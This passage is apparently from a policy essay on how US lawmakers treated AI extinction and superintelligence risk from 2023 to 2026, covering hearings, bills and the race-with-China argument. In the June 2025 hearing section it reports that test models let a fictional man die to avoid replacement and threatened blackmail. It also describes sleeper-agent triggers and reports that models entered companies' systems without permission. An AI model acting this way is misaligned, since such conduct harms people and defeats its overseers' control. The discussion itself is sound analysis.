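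Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar* excerpts a television interview in which Casar described superintelligence as AI so powerful that people can no longer control it or turn it off. The bill instead defines superintelligence by ability, so it would cover a system that surpassed people but always obeyed them, and exclude a system of modest ability that nobody could shut down. This choice is defensible, because officials can measure ability more easily than obedience, and a system might obey only until it no longer had to. But the ban would also apply to a developer who had solved the problem of control.

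Six days after the bill's unveiling, President Trump gave the term a third meaning in an executive order. The order, printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and defines it as everything that existing law already calls AI. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the order also gives the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. The order covers only non-statutory documents, so it could not change a definition that Congress enacted. Under either bill, however, an agency might have to use nearly the same words for ordinary software in its letters and for a rare and dangerous system in its legal orders.

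The sponsors of the ban argued that companies were already losing control of their models and could not be trusted to stop. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, presented the bill as a way to keep companies from building machines that humans cannot control. According to MeriTalk, his office also complained that major developers had promised to pause if their technology outran their safeguards, but that none had taken meaningful steps to do so. Sanders answered the charge of alarmism by telling reporters he would rather be an alarmist than a grandfather "asleep at the wheel".

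That answer is persuasive only if the pause would do little harm compared with the harm it might prevent. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI and spoke of the medical breakthroughs he hoped for. The threshold partly supports him, since a protein model like ESM3, trained with about 10^24 operations, would be exempt. But nobody could train a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B during the pause, and general-purpose models also contribute to medical research.

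Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that he preferred "a more measured approach". Casar acknowledged another objection, that the United States should not impose a pause on its own companies without an international agreement. He replied that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments that reflect each company's own tolerance for risk. This is a good argument against self-regulation, but it doesn't address the fear that Chinese developers would continue while American ones waited. The bill would direct the government to seek agreements and use export controls, but these could take years to have much effect, while the pause would start at once. Whether that delay is acceptable depends mainly on whether anyone could control a superintelligence, because a rival that built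 one during the pause might gain a lasting advantage if it could control it, but would gain nothing otherwise.

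## How lawmakers received talk of extinction, 2023 to May 2025

At Senate hearings in 2023, developers and scientists said they feared losing control of AI. Most senators listened, then asked about jobs, elections and the power of large technology companies. Over the next two years, a growing number of politicians in both parties came to see talk of human extinction as an obstacle to dealing with present harms or to winning a race with China. By 2026, however, Sanders and Casar could write a bill based on the fear of losing control.

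### Altman's warning and how Blumenthal read it

On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI testified before the Senate subcommittee that Blumenthal chaired. According to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Blumenthal quoted an old statement in which Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have had in mind the effect on jobs, which was Blumenthal's own biggest nightmare. That reading is implausible, because losing jobs would not end humanity's existence.

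Altman answered the question about jobs, describing GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature" and predicting that the jobs of the future would be better. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and industry critic testifying beside him, then pointed out that employment was not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had not told the senators what was. Altman replied that he feared the industry would "cause significant harm to the world" and said this could happen in many ways. He did not mention extinction, and Blumenthal did not press him.

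Hawley had opened by asking whether AI would resemble the printing press, which spread knowledge and liberty, or the atom bomb, and said nobody in the room knew. The comparison allowed for catastrophe, but his first questions were about whether language models could manipulate voters and whether companies could use personal data to hold people's attention. His office's summary, *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2023), put election integrity and company liability in its headline.

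Senator Dick Durbin, who chaired the full committee, was more surprised that the companies wanted regulation, since he could not remember large companies ever pleading with the Senate for it. Altman had suggested licenses and tests for models above a certain level of capability, while Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted rules for particular uses of AI. Durbin also doubted that Congress could act fast enough, since the Senate's purpose was to slow things down.

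### The scientists' hearing

Two weeks later, Altman and many leading AI scientists signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Blumenthal had earlier taken extinction to mean unemployment, but when the subcommittee met again on July 25, he spoke of "potentially even human extinction" and of a machine programmed to resist being turned off, according to the transcript of that hearing, also titled *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). He wanted a regulatory agency that would research countermeasures as well as write rules.

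All three witnesses gave reasons to worry. Dario Amodei of Anthropic divided the risks into short-term ones such as bias, medium-term ones such as misuse of biology, and the long-term risk that autonomous models might threaten humanity. He spent most of his opening statement on biology. Anthropic had worked with biosecurity experts for six months and found that existing models could supply some of the missing steps in making a biological weapon, though incompletely and unreliably. He expected models to supply all of them within two or three years. Yoshua Bengio said that he and other researchers had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now thought it could arrive within a few years or decades. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had spent most of the past decade studying how people could keep power over entities more powerful than themselves.

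Russell compared humanity's response so far to receiving an email from aliens announcing their arrival and sending back an out-of-office reply. He wanted a kill switch for any system that broke into other computers or copied itself, and he wanted the government to recall systems that broke the rules. He argued that the threat of a recall would give companies a strong financial reason to find out how their systems worked. Bengio estimated that good regulation could make a rogue AI perhaps 100 times less likely, but he gave no calculation, so the figure is best taken as an expression of confidence.

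Blumenthal's first question after these statements was about the 2024 election. Senator Amy Klobuchar asked about fake political videos and about callers who imitate a grandchild's voice to steal money. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee described a country singer who had to refresh a Spotify playlist 13 times before it offered a song by a woman. Hawley asked about Google's stake in Anthropic, the supply of chips from Taiwan, and Kenyan contractors who earned between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour screening violent text for ChatGPT. He said the "true nightmare" was a world in which one, two or three corporations controlled AI.

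The senators mostly treated loss of control as one worry on a long list. Blumenthal said that the dangers were "not just extinction but loss of jobs". This doesn't show that the senators thought the witnesses were wrong, since some had their own reasons to raise other issues. A senator from Tennessee has musicians among her constituents, and Hawley had long campaigned against large technology companies.

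When Blumenthal returned to the subject, he overstated the testimony, telling the witnesses they all agreed that superhuman AI was perhaps "just a couple of years away". The two-year estimates in their testimony were mainly about biological weapons. Amodei replied that truly autonomous models would take longer, though perhaps not much longer, and Bengio said superhuman AI might take a few years or a couple of decades. If it did not arrive within two years, a senator who had planned for it might conclude that the scientists had been wrong, although most of them had never made that prediction.

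Blumenthal also dismissed the pause in AI development that some experts had requested. He said it would not happen, because companies were in a gold rush. He preferred licenses, outside audits and "safety brakes" that could stop a system from spreading.

### The insiders' hearing

On September 17, 2024, the subcommittee heard from people who had worked inside or close to AI companies. One was Helen Toner, who had served on OpenAI's board until late 2023. In *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (Toner, 2024), she told the senators she would focus on subjects where discussion inside the leading companies differed most from public discussion. She said many people at these companies took building AGI seriously as a goal and thought the result could be anything from extreme disruption to human extinction.

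Saunders (2024), who had spent three years on OpenAI's technical staff, made a similar point in *Written Testimony of William Saunders*. He said companies were raising billions of dollars to build AGI, which OpenAI defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition gave the senators a more direct link between AGI and jobs than Blumenthal had found in 2023, because a system that met it could do most paid work.

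Former insiders are good witnesses to what their colleagues believed and what companies were trying to do. Their testimony is weaker evidence that the companies would succeed, because people who have built their careers on a technology tend to expect a lot from it. Still, the testimony made it harder for senators to dismiss AGI as a subject only for science fiction and philosophy seminars when companies were raising money to build it.

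### What the participants took for granted

These three hearings belonged to a series of six called "Oversight of AI". The others dealt with legislation, journalism and election deepfakes. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied all six, which included 21 witnesses and 15 hours of recorded testimony, looking for assumptions about technology that industry witnesses introduced and senators accepted. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented, then went through the testimony statement by statement and grouped passages of one to six lines into themes.

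The study identifies three claims about AI. The first is that AI will bring enormous benefits. Altman said OpenAI hoped one day to help cure cancer and deal with climate change, but added that its current systems could not. Blumenthal later listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses", without the qualification. The second is that AI is inevitable. A witness from the chip company Nvidia and Senator Cory Booker both said the genie was out of the bottle. The third, which Leach calls AI nationalism, is that American companies are building technology that carries American values, so restricting them would help China.

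The first finding is persuasive, and the July transcript suggests that it applies to dangers too. Blumenthal removed the uncertainty from Bengio's timeline, as he had from Altman's hopes. Politicians who repeat technical testimony tend to make it simpler and more certain.

Leach also argues that belief in inevitability made Altman and Blumenthal unwilling to consider regulation that would slow AI or limit the companies' power. But Altman had proposed licensing, which can slow a company down considerably, and Blumenthal called for a licensing regime in the same hearing at which he ruled out a pause. Blumenthal seems to have thought Congress could shape the development of AI but could not stop it.

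Of the 21 witnesses in the study's table, eight came only from the technology industry, three came partly from it, and two had recently left it. Three others came from media companies or their trade associations. No witness represented a labor union, although both Blumenthal and Hawley named workers among their main concerns. Leach classifies nobody as a current member of civil society, but this may be too strict, since one witness was advising a California group that works on technology and democracy. The study's text also describes industry representatives as "ten of sixteen participants", which doesn't match the 21 witnesses in the table.

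The study also does not count how often each theme appeared, so readers cannot tell whether inevitability dominated the hearings or came up only a few times. It does not mention a second person checking the coding, which matters because Leach set out to find industry influence. It covers only one subcommittee, with two unusually interested leaders. It shows that these assumptions were present but cannot show that they determined what Congress did.

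### The closed forum on doomsday scenarios

Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer thought ordinary hearings were too slow for AI, so in June 2023 he promised a series of "AI Insight Forums" instead. Tech Policy Press' *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* lists "guarding against doomsday scenarios" among the planned topics. The forum on that topic, the eighth of nine, took place on December 6, 2023. In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023), Schumer set aside one hour for long-term risks and another for solutions.

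Axios (2023) named some of the people invited to the closed sessions, including Malo Bourgon of MIRI, Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO, the country's largest federation of labor unions. The unions were therefore represented in this private discussion of catastrophe but not in the public hearings.

The participants disagreed widely in their written statements. Bourgon (2023) argued in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* that people should expect to lose control of the future to very capable general AI, and that the regulatory methods of the past 50 years would not be enough. Ng (2023) wrote in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* that AI is a general-purpose technology and that fears of catastrophe are "vastly overhyped". Ng is a prominent AI researcher who runs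 a fund that builds AI companies. Omaar (2023) wrote in *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* that it was misleading to claim that developers were playing God. Omaar worked for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation of technology.

These differences are hard to find in Schumer's summary. In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (2023), he said that everyone could agree that AI posed "both immediate and long-term risks" if left unchecked. Bourgon and Ng could both have accepted this, since he didn't specify how large or likely the risks were. He also said that competition among open-source developers could help safety under certain conditions. The Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence* reports that Schumer told reporters afterward that the panelists had taken a calmer approach than the experts who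 had spoken publicly about threats to civilization.

Because the session was closed, outsiders cannot check Schumer's description of the mood or find out whether any senator challenged Bourgon's argument, though privacy can let senators ask basic questions without embarrassment and may make witnesses more frank. The senators' roadmap, published five months later, asked committees to estimate the risks of AGI, so the forum does not seem to have settled the question for them.

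### Who paid the advisers

Some critics thought money explained why Congress was discussing extinction. In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Horizon paid the salaries of fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. Open Philanthropy had long treated AI catastrophe as a priority and had ties to leading AI companies, including a $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017. The critics feared the fellows would steer Congress away from present harms and toward licensing rules that favored those companies.

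Horizon answered that it was nonpartisan, did not tell fellows what to recommend, and chose people with a range of views. Its defenders pointed out that Congress has few technical experts and has relied on outside fellowships for decades. In December 2023, Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supported another program for AI fellows in Congress. The American Association for the Advancement of Science, which ran that program, said the companies had no influence over the fellows' work.

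The source of an adviser's salary shows who could have influenced an office, but not whether they did. A funder doesn't need to tell fellows how to shape a bill, because it can choose people who already agree with it. But if the fellowships were meant to make Congress concentrate on extinction, they had little visible success. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework of September 2023 never mentioned extinction, and the Romney group's list of extreme risks left out loss of control. Publishing each fellow's funder and assignments would help voters judge the fellows' influence.

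### The turn against safety language

California State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 was the first serious test of whether members of Congress would support a law aimed at preventing AI catastrophes. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Developers of these models would have needed a safety plan and the ability to shut a model down, and the state could have sued them over harms such as mass casualties.

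Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener in August 2024 to oppose the bill. She complained that it concentrated on hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored demonstrated ones such as misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes. She and seven other House Democrats from California then asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it if it passed. They argued that the science of testing AI was too immature to support the bill's requirements and that the bill would harm open-source development. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker, also opposed it.

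The California members who signed the letter supported some AI legislation. Anna Eshoo had co-sponsored Lieu's bill for a national AI commission, and Lofgren helped introduce H.R. 9497, the voluntary testing bill, a few weeks after the letter. Supporters of regulation also accepted their point about testing. Amodei had told the Senate in July 2023 that the science of testing was "in its infancy", but he wanted Congress to pay for better tests while requiring companies to take them, whereas the California members thought the requirements should wait.

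Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He argued that the bill could burden the state's companies and that it covered only the largest models, overlooking smaller, specialized ones that might be just as dangerous.

Republican criticism went further and rejected the emphasis on safety itself. At an international AI summit in Paris on February 11, 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future. He also advised governments to be suspicious when a large established company asks for safety rules, because the rules might protect the company more than the public. This objection, like the same objection to licensing, is strongest against rules that small companies cannot afford to follow. Without trying to show that AI was safe, Vance argued that excessive regulation could kill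 a valuable industry that the United States intended to lead.

By the Senate Commerce Committee's hearing on May 8, 2025, the industry was using the new language too. The hearing was titled "Winning the AI Race", and the witnesses were Altman and executives from Microsoft, the chipmaker AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave. Much of the discussion was about chips, electricity and China. Altman had suggested two years earlier that Congress consider licensing, but when Senator Ted Cruz asked how harmful a heavy-handed system of prior government approval would be, he said it would be "disastrous".

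Altman could say that he had changed his mind about the remedy but not the danger, or that a narrow license for the most capable models differs from the system Cruz described. OpenAI's interests may also have changed. In 2023, it had a clear lead and could expect to help design the rules, but by 2025 it had several strong competitors. Altman's testimony in both years is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous AI is.

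### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Lofgren's complaint belongs to a wider argument that critics of the industry had been making since 2023. It has three premises:

1. Lawmakers and the public have limited attention for AI.
2. Talk of extinction takes up attention that would otherwise go to present harms.
3. As a result, present harms go unaddressed.

Congress has limited attention to give. Committees have few hearing days, and senators in the July 2023 hearing had seven minutes each for a round of questions. But the total attention given to AI is not fixed. Hawley said in May 2023 that nobody could have held such a hearing a year earlier, because the public had not yet noticed the technology. A frightening warning might turn a senator's attention to AI from some other issue.

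In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the second premise on members of the public in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, that May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the results.

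Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows the effect of reading the extinction headlines, compared with reading nothing.

| What participants rated | Earlier study | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.28* (Study 1) | +0.25* |
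| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* (Study 1) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36 (Study 2) | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42 (Study 2) | +0.11 |

An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant at the 5 percent level after correction for multiple testing. The headlines made people somewhat more worried about extinction but did not reliably reduce their other worries. In Study 1, the headlines also slightly increased concern about what AI could do in the present.

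The only result that supports the distraction argument is the fall of 0.42 in Study 2, which just missed significance after the correction (P = 0.051). The fall was small, less than 5 percent of the scale's range, and Study 3 did not reproduce it. Based on Hoes and Gilardi's figures, the true effect in Study 3 is probably between about −0.2 and +0.4, so a fall as large as the one in Study 2 is unlikely.

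The experiments leave much untested. Participants could rate every danger highly without having to choose between them, whereas a committee that spends a day on one subject cannot spend it on another. They also read a few headlines once, which is very different from two years of news coverage and lobbying. Senators may respond differently from the public because they hear from experts, donors and companies. Hoes drew a more cautious conclusion than the paper's title suggests. In comments published by the University of Zurich, she said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

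The record in Congress gives little support to the premise that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. Only one of Schumer's nine forums was about doomsday scenarios, and two of the six "Oversight of AI" hearings were entirely about journalism and election deepfakes. At a July 2023 hearing, three witnesses warned about dangers that included loss of control, but senators spent much of the afternoon asking them about elections, privacy and wages. If anything, present harms drew attention away from the warnings. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report a similar pattern outside Congress. They argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public mobilization, partly because people avoid thinking about death and do not see how the story involves them, while messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise more concern.

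The third premise is partly right, since Congress did little about most present harms from AI before May 2025. But senators described the same failure with social media, which no one could blame on talk of extinction. Hawley complained in 2023 of much talk about large technology companies and "absolutely zero movement" toward putting serious legislation on the Senate floor. Lobbying, disagreement between the parties and scarce floor time explain both failures more simply. Congress did pass a significant law on AI harms in April 2025, the Take It Down Act, which covers sexual images published without consent, including deepfakes. It passed no law on AI extinction in those two years.

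Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. They break the argument into causal claims, such as the claim that extinction talk increases investment in AI, and find little evidence that the talk is the cause. ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. They also note that Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes in the same period that he vetoed the bill on catastrophic risk. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, so a skeptic might discount their judgment, but anyone can check the California example.

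Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs are real. Cleaning biased material out of a model's training data might help job applicants but do nothing to stop a superintelligence, and money spent on one problem is not available for the other. A narrower form of the distraction argument therefore still holds. Talk of extinction can change who gets to speak, even if it may not reduce attention to present harms, because developers of the largest models seem the natural experts on it. The witness lists are consistent with this, although technology executives also dominated hearings on social media. Inviting unions, civil rights groups and consumer advocates would be a better remedy than avoiding the subject.

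### Is the risk too speculative to legislate on?

Ng's and Omaar's objection was different. They thought that fears of catastrophe were exaggerated, so that laws based on them would be mistaken even if Congress had unlimited time. Lofgren's word "hypothetical" carries a similar charge. Put as an argument, it would run:

1. Nobody has good evidence that AI will cause human extinction.
2. Congress should restrict a technology only on good evidence that it will cause harm.
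3. Congress should therefore not restrict AI to prevent extinction.

The first premise was sound in 2023 and is still largely sound. There are no past cases to count, and RAND's researchers declined to estimate the probability. But people who make this argument often treat every step toward catastrophe as equally speculative, and some steps can be tested. Anthropic ran an experiment with existing models in its work on biological weapons. In 2026, models under test entered real companies' systems without permission, which made it hard to keep calling loss of control purely hypothetical. Neither result shows how likely extinction is, but both concern dangers that witnesses described to the Senate in 2023.

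*Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper, responds to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about AI doomsday while AI posed risks in the present. The paper argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Congress had already accepted this principle when it told the government to assess asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, applied it to AI in a remark that Wasil and Durgin quote. He said that Congress should not ignore extinction even if the chance was one in 1,000, because events that unlikely do happen, as with hurricanes and storms.

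With about 8 billion people alive, a one in 1,000 chance of extinction is equivalent, on average, to 8 million deaths:

8,000,000,000 × 0.001 = 8,000,000

That would justify heavy spending on prevention. However, meteorologists have long records of storms, while Beyer's figure was only an illustration. If the true chance were one in a billion, the same calculation would give eight deaths, and many ordinary dangers would deserve more of Congress's time. A skeptic can accept the principle and still reject the conclusion by arguing that the probability is extremely small. But that requires an argument about how AI systems work. It isn't enough to point out that nobody has proved the danger.

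The uncertainty also matters more for laws that impose a heavier burden. Requiring a company to test a model and report the results is a small burden compared with 8 million deaths, and it would produce some of the evidence that skeptics say is missing. A pause on all large models is a far greater burden, so it needs stronger evidence. SB 1047 fell between the two. Its opponents could reasonably have said that its liability rules were too burdensome given the evidence available in 2024, but that objection to particular provisions would not rule out a less burdensome law.

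The predicted benefits of AI are as open to the charge of speculation as the dangers. In July 2023, Russell valued successful AGI at $14 quadrillion or more, and senators in these hearings often spoke of cures for cancer that no AI system had yet produced. A senator who rejects unproven dangers as a reason to restrict AI can't consistently cite unproven cures as a reason to leave it alone.

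## How superintelligence became a subject in Congress, from June 2025

Seven weeks after the Senate's "Winning the AI Race" hearing, a House committee on competition with China held a hearing with much the same aim. This time, several members also asked what would happen if nobody could control the AI system that won the race. By the end of 2026, superintelligence was the subject of at least two bills. The president, who had dismissed the danger, was by then talking about guardrails.

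### The hearing of June 25, 2025

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party heard three witnesses: Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy; Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who ran government affairs for the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group; and Thomas Mahnken, who headed the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defense think tank. The chairman, Michigan Republican John Moolenaar, opened the hearing by declaring "a new Cold War" with AI at its center.

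Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat, played a film clip of what he called a rogue AI army that had escaped human control, and then announced his AGI Safety Act. Later he asked Clark about an Anthropic experiment in which an AI named Alex learned that a man named Kyle wanted to replace it. He asked whether Alex, given the chance, had let Kyle die to save itself. Clark replied that researchers test models in extreme scenarios and study what they do. When Krishnamoorthi pressed him for a yes or no, Clark confirmed that Alex had let Kyle die.

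Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked about a similar test. Anthropic had made its model Claude Opus 4 an assistant at a fictional company, with access to emails implying that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. In some runs, Claude threatened to reveal the affair. Dunn asked whether he should worry that his own computer might use his banking data against him. Clark said no, because American companies look for such behavior and publish what they find. Dunn then asked whether a Chinese model could behave well for six months and then change. Clark said that a developer could build in a "sleeper agent", which acts normally until it receives a trigger phrase. He said one of Anthropic's teams would need about a month to check a model for one, and Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt a lot better.

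His doubt was reasonable, because publishing test results warns people about a model's behavior but does not prevent it. The blackmail test is also limited evidence of danger, since the researchers set up an extreme situation to produce the behavior, and Clark said nobody had yet seen it in real use.

Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, called superintelligence one of the largest existential threats the country faced. She asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their systems, and whether a loss of control by any country, including the United States, could produce an independent AI that every government would have to deal with. She had spent most of her time on agency budgets and electricity, so she had to request the answers in writing.

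Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked about AI systems that could soon do their own research and development. Clark replied that nobody would want a system to design its successor if it occasionally tries blackmail. Moran also asked what red line China must not cross. Beall put it at the point where a system could "build itself and build its successors". Moran agreed and repeated that the United States had to win the race, although Beall's red line applied to American companies as much as to Chinese ones.

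Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, said the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of" many members. He told Beall, "You noted that if we lose this race, it could trigger a global crisis." Beall had actually said that there could be a crisis if any nation, particularly a hostile one, developed superintelligence, and Johnson turned that warning into a reason to build it first.

Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, wanted an agreement like the Geneva Conventions to limit the most dangerous uses of AI. Mahnken said the world was very far from such an agreement because nobody knew how AI would develop. He preferred that the United States lead its allies toward a democratic approach.

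Four of the 14 members who spoke, two from each party, raised loss of control. Another four spoke only about competition and what it would take to win.

| Subject | Members |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | Krishnamoorthi, Dunn, Tokuda, Moran |
| Competition only | Moolenaar, Torres, Hinson, Nunn |
| Other risks, or how to regulate | Carson (propaganda), LaHood (state laws), Moulton (international rules), Johnson (safety against speed), Brown (jobs), Khanna (testing and jobs) |

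The count involves some judgment. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, mentioned superintelligence only as something to win. Even the four members in the first row spent much of their time on Chinese chatbots, chip smuggling or the power grid.

Transformer judged that members showed an awareness of the issue that would have been "unthinkable just months ago". That is fair compared with the Senate hearing that May, but Blumenthal had spoken of human extinction two years earlier. It was new for members of a committee on China to raise loss of control themselves and to have recent experiments to cite.

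The hearing settled less about what Congress should do. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked whether the riskiest AI should have to pass an outside check. Clark said it was too early to decide, because government and industry first had to agree on tests, ideally within a year. He also expected "powerful AI", which he compared to a country of geniuses in a data center, by late 2026 or early 2027. On that schedule, Congress would have had six to nine months to make the tests compulsory. S. 3312 had taken more than eight months just to get through committee. Clark's forecast proved fairly good. Walker (2026), in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in September 2026 that the company's new model might be powerful enough to qualify as AGI.

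### The race argument

Torres gave the clearest version of the argument for speed. He compared the contest to the race against Nazi Germany for the atomic bomb and said that the first country to reach superintelligence would probably become the superpower of the century and set the rules for everyone else. With its unstated step included, the argument is:

1. The first country to build the strongest AI will gain lasting power over the others.
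2. China will keep trying to build it, whatever the United States does.
3. If the United States slows down, China will get there first.
4. The United States must therefore not slow down.

The best support for the first premise is that AI might speed up AI research. A country whose systems improved themselves might pull further ahead each month. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told a House subcommittee that September to expect at least one sudden leap in ability once AI outperformed the best human researchers (House Oversight Committee, *Shaping Tomorrow*, hearing transcript, 2025).

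But the leap might not give anyone lasting power. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States did. Hammond himself said that the cost of matching an advance in AI falls by orders of magnitude, and that America might invent AGI while China put it into factories and got the economic growth. Mahnken described China as a "fast follower" that improves on other countries' inventions. The blogger thezvi replied in *Congress Asks Better Questions* that speeding up is a poor answer to a fast follower, which will follow at the new pace.

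The evidence for the second premise was thin. Beall recalled seeing a book about machine learning on Xi Jinping's shelf during a televised speech in 2018, which shows an interest in AI but not a plan to build superintelligence. Mahnken offered only a "suspicion" that nobody in China was having a similar conversation about risk. Nine months later, Senator Banks was still asking the Pentagon about China's aims. Even if the premise was false in 2025, it could become true, because China might start racing once it saw a rival close to success.

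The United States can slow China down even if it cannot make China stop. Beall said the two countries' relative speed is what matters. He cited an estimate that smugglers had taken 100,000 advanced AI chips, worth about $2 billion, into China in the previous year. Hammond thought China had about as much talent as the United States and far more new electricity, and that only restrictions on chip exports kept it from taking the lead. If they were right, enforcing those restrictions could protect the American lead while developers took more care.

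Johnson questioned the third premise by asking Clark how much getting safety right would hurt America's chances. Clark replied that carmakers sell more cars because of seat belts and airbags, and that AI companies had so far found no trade-off. His argument holds for the kinds of safety that customers notice, such as a model following instructions reliably. It is less convincing for a model's rare tendency to deceive its developers, which customers may never discover. Mahnken, asked the same question, said too much emphasis on safety could "absolutely" slow the country down.

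How much it would do so depends on the rule. Suppose American developers are 12 months ahead and each new model has to spend three months in government testing. If they can work on the next model in the meantime, every release comes three months late and the lead falls to nine months. If they have to stop work during each test, the lead disappears after four models:

12 − 4 × 3 = 0

The race argument is therefore much stronger against a long pause than against testing, although its supporters often use it against both.

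### Humanity against time

Beall accepted that America was racing China for economic and military advantage, and he wanted America to win through "deregulation and acceleration". But he told the committee that there was a second race, toward superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time". In his written testimony to the House, he added that this race "cannot be won – only survived". If people cannot control a superintelligence, the country that builds one first gains no power from it, contrary to the first premise of the race argument.

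Supporters of racing can reply that American companies are more careful. Clark said that DeepSeek tested its models for agreement with Communist Party doctrine and did no other safety work. If so, an American victory would at least improve the odds that someone stayed in control. This is probably the best argument for racing, but it gives the leader a reason to slow down at some point. A 12-month lead makes the world safer only if developers use some of those months for safety work, which the argument's conclusion rules out.

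Beall's distinction has a weakness, because both races use the same companies, chips and models. A company that improves its coding assistant for customers also improves the tool it uses to automate its own research. Beall's red line at automated research would separate the two races in principle, but Hammond said self-improvement was arriving "in gradations", and engineers at AI companies already joked that they only prodded the AI to fix its mistakes instead of writing code. Congress would therefore have to decide how much automation to allow.

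Beall also exaggerated how far scientists agreed. He wrote in his testimony that Nobel laureates in physics and computer science were speaking "in unison" of existential risk. Some leading researchers, such as the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, have dismissed the danger. There is also no Nobel Prize in computer science, an error Beall corrected when he spoke.

He proposed two steps to survive the second race. The first was a classified government program to measure the risks of weapons and loss of control, much like the one Hawley and Blumenthal put into S. 2938 three months later. The second was a narrow dialogue with China, perhaps leading to a treaty, if uncontrollable systems seemed imminent. He compared this to the superpowers stepping back from nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis.

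Beall made any deal conditional on a way to verify it, which addresses the usual objection that China would cheat. Inspectors could start with the largest data centers, which are hard to hide. But verification gets harder as training becomes more efficient, because a project that needs far less computing might no longer stand out. Waiting until the danger is imminent could therefore mean waiting too long. Beall seemed to recognize this problem when he told Moulton that governments act either too early or too late on anything that changes exponentially.

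Moulton said that American companies were already following good norms and that "the concern is China", but China would have little reason to sign the agreement he proposed if it was meant to restrain only China. A workable treaty would also have to limit what American companies could build, which few members at the hearing seemed ready to accept.

### September and October 2025

The subject next came up at a hearing on September 17, when Hammond testified before a House Oversight subcommittee. Its chairwoman, Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, asked him to define the "singularity" and say when it would come. Hammond said the term could mean the point at which AI systems build their own successors. He called 2026 a "pretty aggressive" forecast but expected something like it within the decade. A few minutes later, another Republican, John McGuire of Virginia, told Hammond that he had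 predicted 2026.

Mace asked what worried Hammond most about reaching that point. He answered, "That we lose control in some manner", either of the systems themselves or of powerful abilities that spread faster than institutions could adapt. Mace took this as a danger of hacking, in which an AI could break into every power grid at once. Her version left out losing control of the systems themselves.

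Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, read aloud I. J. Good's 1965 passage on the intelligence explosion but left out Good's condition that the machine be docile enough to control. He later asked how anyone could give AI the right values when people could not agree on what free speech means. Hammond said this was an unsolved problem.

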